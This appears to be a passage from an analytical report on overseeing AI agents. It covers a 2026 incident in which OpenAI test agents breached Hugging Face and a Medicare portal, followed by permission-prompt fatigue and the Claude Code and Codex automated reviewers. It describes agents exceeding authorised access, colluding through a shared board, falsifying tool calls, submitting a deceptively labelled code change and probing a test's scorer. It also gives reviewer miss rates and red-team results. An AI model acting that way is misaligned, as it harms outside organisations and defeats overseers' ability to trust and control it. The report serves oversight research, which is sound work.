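The delay was much longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least ten of those days passed after OpenAI knew, and better monitoring could not have shortened that part of the delay. Until an agent's operator shares what it knows, the owner of the affected system can respond only to what it detects itself. Hugging Face,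 for example, had already replaced some of its stolen credentials when OpenAI called.

### What the logs recovered

Within about a day of investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI used its records to connect the activity to Hugging Face. The agents had stored files in an account on an outside service. Responders preserved those files, found Hugging Face credentials in them and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its breach. It had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail, because OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials, some of which Hugging Face had already replaced.

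OpenAI's responders also used the records to guide the clean-up. In the first hours of 20 July, they disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They blocked ExploitGym from running and began rebuilding the compromised systems. Even so, OpenAI found another version of the main model still running on 29 July, six days after staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped.

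According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. SecurityBrief UK reports that it used AI agents to work through the log, list the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Output filters hindered the investigation at first. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the leading commercial models refused to analyse the malicious software, so Hugging Face turned to another model, GLM. OpenAI's filters, which the company had disabled for the attacking agents, also blocked METR's investigators until OpenAI switched them off.

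No log could retrieve what the agents had copied. They had downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and some private data.

OpenAI and METR also disagree about why the agents attacked, even with more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, since many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months.

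### Harm that no single action shows

Suppose the shop's refund agent needs a manager's approval for any refund above €1,000, and it makes 30 refunds of €40 to the same customer. A check on individual actions passes all 30. A monitor that reads the agent's whole sequence of actions can add them up to €1,200. But if 30 agents each make one refund to that customer, every sequence looks normal, and only a comparison across agents reveals the total.

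The Hugging Face attack depended on this kind of division of labour. One agent found credentials and posted them to the board, and others used them. Another agent read stolen results that other agents had copied to a public page, without entering Hugging Face's internal servers. A reviewer with only that agent's record would have seen it open four files on a public website.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why such cases are hard to review. The information needed to understand a decision is spread over several agents, and no single log contains all of it. Sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm results from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and when it happens a reviewer can attribute the outcome only to the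 agents as a group.

A harmless example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. An OpenAI agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, the Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it was not real. Creating an empty file is very safe in itself, so a reviewer who checked only that action would have had little reason to reject it.

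Organisations may have such a system without planning one. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, including a shared folder, as a link. They found that few companies deliberately connect their agents, and OpenAI had not meant to connect its agents either. Testing each agent separately would miss how agents affect one another, so the framework recommends testing the whole group in a controlled environment, over enough rounds for unexpected behaviour to develop.

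### When the reviewers are saturated

Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can review. Past that point, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, leads reviewers to stop forming their own view of the work. They also develop approval fatigue and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work at all. A saturated team can keep approving requests for a long time before a serious error reveals the problem.

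OpenAI's message board received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 560 an hour. At three minutes each, as in the earlier queue example, reading them as they arrived would have kept 28 people busy around the clock. That excludes the transcripts of the agents' work, which were far longer. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text.

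In their framework, Reid and colleagues first propose a limit on each reviewer's workload. An organisation should track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. If the work exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should also insert known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. This last measure seems especially useful because a reviewer who approves everything can look very efficient until tested. Reid and colleagues present these as options for organisations to weigh, and do not measure how well they work in practice.

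Saturation explains why nobody could have followed the message board by reading it, but not what happened on 27 June, when people had read the alert and understood much of it. The framework's separate remedy, giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, cancel its access and undo its work, fits that case better. OpenAI's staff may have had that authority, but they had no rule for when to use it.

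### Monitoring sequences of actions

OpenAI was already changing how it monitored agents when it discovered the link to Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes a separate problem with a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole trajectories (the sequences of steps an agent takes towards a result), and then restored limited access. OpenAI explains that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the outcome. The monitor therefore has to assess the likely outcome of the sequence as well as whether the next action is allowed.

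After the breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and testing. Its report describes the new process as follows:

1. An automated monitor examines an agent's available reasoning, its tool calls and the sequence they form. It looks for signs such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around a safeguard.
2. If it finds something concerning, the system notifies security and research staff. OpenAI's goal is to do this within 30 minutes.
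3. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.
4. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given type at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. The fourth step matters most in a case like 27 June, because responders now stop a test unless they have a reason to let it continue.

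OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. When one found the others, it wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But OpenAI developed the monitoring after studying this incident, and its report gives no false-positive rate. If a test ran 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly paged staff about 1% of them, staff would have 200 false alarms to disprove, each within 30 minutes. They would soon be pausing much legitimate work or dismissing alerts too quickly. OpenAI's reconstruction of a past attack cannot show how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work or how it performs against behaviour its designers have not seen.

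The monitoring also takes resources. In August remarks quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

METR's experience suggests that review by AI agents can also fail. Its investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one case and invented differences between two datasets in another. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. One attacking agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check the first, suggested that the first might have exaggerated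 the problem. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, although its investigators could not have finished in six days without the agents.

Monitors also need a reliable record. METR found that agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all in what appeared to be small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither organisation explains the difference. OpenAI's monitors also read the agents' reasoning, which METR found the agents showed little interest in falsifying. Reid and colleagues warn that this could change, since a model's written reasoning does not always match what it does, and pressure from monitoring could teach agents to hide their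 messages.

For the riskiest tests, OpenAI has also cut off the agents' direct and indirect internet access with two separate layers of network isolation. If these layers hold, an agent that discovers another message board will be unable to reach an outside company while staff decide what to do.

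## Permission prompts in Claude Code: how much people catch

During the July tests, OpenAI's agents kept working while staff decided what an alert meant. With a permission prompt, the agent instead stops, shows a person what it is about to do, and continues only if the person agrees. Claude Code normally worked this way until recently. In March, it still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

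Permission prompts protect users only if they refuse the requests they should, and Anthropic's own figures suggest that few do. In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Users still see prompts if they choose manual mode or if their organisation uses Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

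### What the user sees

The example in Anthropic's documentation is a box headed "Bash command", after the program that runs typed instructions. It describes the action as "Run the test suite", shows the command, npm test, and asks whether to proceed. The user has four options:

- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for npm test commands
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no

Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce future prompts. "Don't ask again" saves a rule in the project's settings that applies to later sessions too. A "no" without a comment usually stops the agent, and the user then has to tell it what to do instead, so "yes" is nearly always easier for someone who wants the work finished.

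The permission prompt also leaves out much of what the user needs to know. For example, "npm test" runs a saved script, as Replit's "npm run db:push" does, and the agent may have edited that script ten minutes earlier. The agent also writes the description shown in the prompt. Anthropic withholds such descriptions from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision, but shows them to people.

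Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' answers depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where the agent was running. A user answering a prompt has to recall most of this information. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. The "Don't ask again" option treats even one quick approval as a lasting preference by turning it into a standing rule.

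*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time even though the agent's log, directly above the prompt, showed that the script sent its output to an outside server. Across three commands of this kind, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attempts to steal data or run hostile code. Familiar script names seem to make people less suspicious even when the evidence is on the screen.

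### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the feature launched in March, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic believes many users are "clicking through reflexively".

That may be true, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests and one who read nothing would approve 100%. An overall rate of 97% therefore doesn't show whether users caught the harmful one. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from tired users or from an agent that made fewer bad proposals.

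Anthropic points out that users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. A plan outlines what the agent intends to do, and the user can approve it before the agent edits anything. People probably do read plans more closely than permission requests. But the button for rejecting a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user ask for changes, so many rejections may be ordinary revisions. Neither percentage measures how many dangerous proposals people caught.

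Users' settings are better evidence of fatigue, because they show how many people have arranged not to be asked. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The share of all users with a rule that let almost anything through could therefore be nearly half, which would be almost everyone who had a rule, or about a quarter.

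A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Users in these sessions can't catch anything at a prompt, and the approval rate doesn't include these sessions.

A survey from outside Anthropic found similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of these developers, 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

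Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to approve permission prompts without close review. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% compared with 43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents.

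Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of request without careful review, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. However, the survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, so it cannot show how many harmful requests they approved.

### One dangerous command in each session

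To measure how often people catch harmful requests, researchers have to show them one and count the refusals. Anthropic commissioned such an experiment through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

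Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of cases where only one of the two refused. The other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

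The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Because there were so many testers, the sampling error on their figure is about two percentage points either way, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

People also added little to the automated check. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six, or about 5%. If these testers had been a second check after auto mode, the other 110 would still have passed both. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might do better, but the experiment did not include that arrangement.

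Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so it compares different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have approved prompts faster from the start, and Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command.

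Early in the session, testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, even if it explains the whole decline over the session. Shorter shifts and regular breaks could at best return the approval rate to about 83%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 13.6% applies to people at work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this test of its own product, and published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It has not published the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no false-positive rate for either side of the experiment, even though a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

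Anthropic's testers also had nothing to lose if a command wiped a borrowed test machine, while refusing a command might delay a paid task. They did have some reason to be careful, because they knew that someone was evaluating them. Developers might well be more careful with their own company's database, though Wu and colleagues' survey gives little support for this. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers, for six of the seven types.

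Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment does not contradict this, since it measured typical testers rather than the most careful ones. A company that follows the advice still needs to find out whether its own reviewers are that careful.

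The difference matters for the company in the earlier example, whose agents take 5,000 actions an hour. Its filter sends reviewers 0.45 harmful actions an hour among about 50 false alarms. In the queueing calculations, reviewers judged every case correctly. If they caught only 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw, they would stop one about every 16 hours, while the agents attempted one every two hours. With three reviewers, each would also pass the 50-prompt mark after about three hours. People who review flags full-time may be far better at it than programmers interrupted mid-task, but the company should measure this before relying on it.

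### Why people stop looking

People did considerably better in two other experiments. In the scalex.dev game, players missed about a third of the threats. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who approved each action individually let through 40% of this overreach.

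| Experiment | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| scalex.dev, over 40,000 plays | about 34% | about 33% |
| Yan, 34 participants approving each action | 7 of 18 (39%) | 40% |
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | one prompt per session | 86% |

Harmful requests were much rarer in Anthropic's experiment, which most likely explains the contrast. Someone who has just refused two commands out of five expects another bad one, but someone who has approved 40 harmless commands in a row expects the next to be harmless too. The three experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the game warned players about threats, and its commands varied in difficulty. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of attempts to read data the agent had no reason to access, such as stored passwords. We therefore cannot isolate the effect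 of rarity from these results, but real work resembles the last row of the table far more than the first two.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked "rm -rf dist/", which routinely clears out old build files, 45% of the time. A programmer who refused harmless requests that often would get little use from an agent.

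Wu and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and monitor a machine less closely when they are busy with something else. Both findings apply to permission prompts, which appear repeatedly and interrupt people doing other work.

Automation bias can mislead even attentive people. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. They could presumably see the object but trusted the car to deal with it. A permission prompt invites similar trust because the agent has chosen a command and described it reassuringly before the user has considered what should happen next.

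*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects these problems to what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As automation takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the system. The operator therefore becomes worse at handling the rare, difficult cases that the machine hands over. A programmer who wrote a project's test script would probably notice if it had started sending data elsewhere, but one who let an agent write it may never have seen what it contained.

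Mitchell and colleagues argue that the usual design of agents makes this worse. The same person uses and supervises the agent, so the supervisor wants the work to continue. The interface also arranges plans, reasoning and tool calls around the agent's process rather than the reviewer's decision. They also warn of a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, and an agent trained to win approval learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not show that this has happened in a permission system.

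Their remedies are meant to make people think at the few moments that matter. A reviewer might record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what assumption the approval rests on. Developers can group related changes so that people judge them together, and set limits within which the agent can act without asking. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and assign reviews to people who do not benefit when the agent finishes. The proposals depend on one another. Answering a 30-second question is reasonable for five decisions a day, but for 300 it would take two and a half hours, and people would soon type anything to get past it.

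Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors, as Reid and colleagues do, and call them canaries. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large canary test, and a company could run a small version on its own staff by occasionally changing the text of a prompt, with no risk to its systems. Regular canaries would also make bad requests less rare, which should improve reviewers' attention if rarity is part of the problem. Staff may reasonably object, though, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that an employer could misuse.

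The position paper collects remedies from other fields but doesn't test them together on people who supervise agents. It also cites early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their overreliance. That could be a serious obstacle for vendors, because their customers can switch to a product that shows fewer prompts.

### When asking more lets more through

If attention runs out, a prompt about a harmless action uses up some of what the next harmful one needs. The independent researcher Emre Turan built a simulation of this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. His reviewer judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse:

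$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, $\ell$ is the number of requests so far, and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Each further request lowers $r$ by two percentage points, to 50% at the 50th request and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

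Turan gave this reviewer a set of 125 coding-agent actions, of which he had labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An automated guard scored each action for risk and sent everything above a threshold to the reviewer. Turan then varied the threshold. At a capacity of 25, these were the results for the best threshold and for full review:

| Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through |
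|---|---|
| 64% | 42% |
| 100% | 57% |

Escalating every action let through about 47 of the 83 dangerous ones, compared with about 35 when the guard did not escalate the 45 actions it rated least risky. Some of those 45 were dangerous and ran without review, but leaving them out of the queue meant the reviewer reached many of the other dangerous actions earlier, while still fairly alert. Under full escalation, 61 of the 125 reviews took place at the 20% minimum, compared with 16 at the lower escalation rate.

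In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. Escalating less often delays such an attack but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can keep adding harmless actions.

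Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and he says the result follows from that assumption. Two-thirds of the actions he used were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so a company should not copy the 64%. His labels are also debatable. When he had a language model play three types of reviewer, the "pragmatic" one called 87 of the actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45.

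Turan's simulated reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while the testers in Anthropic's experiment started at about 17%. If reviewers at work resemble those testers, asking them less often would help little, because they have little attention to lose. The simulation is more relevant to someone who reads carefully at first and then tires, such as a specialist whose only job is reviewing. For that person, cutting needless prompts could matter as much as improving the guard.

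### Approving a plan instead

A plan lets a person make one larger decision instead of many small ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the project until the user approves the plan. The user can let it continue in auto mode, review each edit individually, or send it back to keep planning.

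Plans help users catch the mistakes that concern them most. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted agents, 65% mentioned a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% a risky or destructive command. A user can spot the first two in a written plan without knowing what the commands do. If the plan proposes to rewrite the payment system and the user wanted a new button, the user can reject it after a minute's reading and avoid hours of wasted work. This probably explains part of the 39% rejection rate.

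A plan cannot show what the agent will do when something unexpected happens. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after it encountered the mismatched credential. A plan written that morning would have described a routine task and would not have warned Crane that his database was at risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that even experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The agent may also read a file or web page that contains hostile instructions after the user has approved the plan.

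Approving a plan can also remove later checks. If the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, the first "yes" to a plan turns off nearly all further prompts for that session. The user is then approving both the plan and whatever the agent does in response to unforeseen events.

A middle option is for the agent to ask again at chosen points during the task. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred such checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more problems that way. Wu and colleagues similarly found that 65% of their respondents wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

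Users could try to define those points in advance by writing their own policies. In Yan's first 94 valid responses, however, people who had written such policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action individually. Only 16 of the 94 had written policies, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Even so, the direction of the difference is a reason not to assume that people foresee risks better than they spot them.

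Claude Code lets an administrator or user write "ask" rules, which force a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. If a plan settles the direction and a few ask rules cover actions such as deleting a database, the remaining prompts would be rare enough to read, and each would concern something serious. But the rules match the text of a command, so they have the same gaps as the text filters in the 290 reports. If a deletion must never happen by mistake, the user also needs to limit what the agent's credentials can reach.

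## Automated reviewers that check an action before it runs

An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or denies an agent's proposed action. One example is auto mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Both check an action when a permission prompt would otherwise appear, so a correct denial prevents the damage. But they examine only some of what an agent does, and they make mistakes.

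### A force push in Claude Code

Suppose a developer asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request, a set of code changes that colleagues haven't yet accepted into the main project. The agent tidies the changes and proposes running "git push --force". This command replaces the shared copy of the work with the agent's version, which can erase changes a colleague has added in the meantime.

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of checks in auto mode:

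1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or an administrator has written. A "deny" rule for force pushes would settle the matter here. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one for every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.
2. Most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, run without review.
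3. Nearly everything else, including this push, goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, the agent's earlier tool calls (apart from lookups) and the proposed command. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain hostile instructions from a file or web page. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of real harmful actions. But if the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine from this limited input whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

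A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, first gives a yes or no. If it flags the command, a slower check examines the same material and reasons through whether a rule forbids the action, whether an exception applies, and whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's default rules block force pushes. To lift the block, the developer has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch (line of work) that the agent may overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough.

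After a denial, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue, such as saving its version under a new name or asking the developer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If the classifier gives no usable answer, Claude Code denies the action, but if a hook times out, the action goes ahead.

An unattended run has no user to prompt, so in Anthropic's original design it ended when it reached either limit. Under the rules in force by late November 2026, the blocked action does not run, but the agent keeps working. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also gives an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions more chances to get one approved.

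### The same push in Codex

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, the agent can read files, edit them inside a chosen folder and run commands there, all without network access. It can therefore rewrite the code and run the tests without review. Pushing the code needs the network, so the sandbox blocks it and the agent must ask to run the push outside. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature only changes who answers that request, from the user to a second Codex agent, and leaves the sandbox's limits the same.

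The reviewing agent receives the exact request and a condensed record of the session. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it sees the main agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. The tool results might show that a colleague also works on the branch. They could also contain hostile text, which is why Anthropic withholds them from its classifier. Neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice across the two products, so it is hard to say which approach gives the better reviewer.

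If the reviewer denies the push, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to work around the denial to get the same outcome. The agent may continue with a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive denials, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

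*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720, which would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, went to the automated reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

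The company from the earlier examples, whose agents take 5,000 actions an hour, would have 360 requests an hour at these ratios. If each request took three minutes to review, the company would need 18 full-time reviewers. With Auto-review, a person would receive one or two requests an hour. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox's settings, so another company's queue could be much longer.

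The reviewer refused all three cases that reach the user. If it wrongly approves a harmful action, that action is among the 713, and nobody is asked about it.

To estimate false alarms, Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests from OpenAI staff that users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is the false-positive rate only if users were right to approve every request, which is doubtful given how readily people approve prompts. Users may have wrongly approved some of the requests that Auto-review denied, as well as some that it also approved.

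On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. It missed 0.7% of prompt injection attacks, in which hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page redirect the agent. That second figure counts only hostile code, stolen secrets and uploads to outsiders. The miss rate rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to need blocking.

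### What the slower check costs

Anthropic reported how the fast filter in auto mode performs alone and with the slower check behind it:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Harmful actions missed, of 52 real overeager ones | Attempted data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

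The slower check examines only the actions that the fast filter has flagged, so it cannot catch a harmful action that the filter passed. Adding it can reduce false positives, but it can also increase misses by releasing harmful actions that the filter had flagged correctly.

In the company's fleet, with 5,000 actions an hour and one in 10,000 harmful, the fast filter alone would wrongly block about 425 actions an hour. Adding the slower check would reduce that to about 20, but a harmful action would get through about every 12 hours instead of every 30. Most companies would probably accept this, since agents facing 425 false refusals an hour would get little done and their users would soon switch the check off. A company whose agents handle irreversible payments might reasonably prefer the fast filter alone.

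A false alarm is also less disruptive here than in a human review queue. The agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task, so it loses only one attempt.

Anthropic examined the classifier's misses and found that in most of them it had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

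The 17% is an imprecise estimate because it rests on only 52 actions, of which about nine got through. (The fast filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.) The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced such a result:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

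Here $p$ is the observed share (9/52), $n$ is the number of actions (52), and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives a range of about 9% to 30%. At 9%, the company would miss one harmful action a day, and at 30% it would miss one every seven hours. Narrowing the range to ±3 percentage points would take about 600 real harmful actions, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt them in ordinary work and someone has to notice.

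The choice of sample may also bias the result, because Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a model to recognise too.

Evidence from Anthropic's customers is weaker. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a denial, which Anthropic offers as a sign that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false positives alone would produce a denial in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions each, so a classifier that stops nothing harmful could produce the same figure as a useful one.

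### Later tests of auto mode

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June. The sample came from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Unrequested harm at least that severe appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

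Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode if users left it running on longer and more ambitious tasks.

Because the shares cover only flagged sessions, they also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions and 63 cases of serious harm, all of them flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no serious harm. Anthropic gives the shares but not the numbers of sessions behind them. A stronger test would assign sessions to the two modes at random and count serious harm among all of them.

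Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

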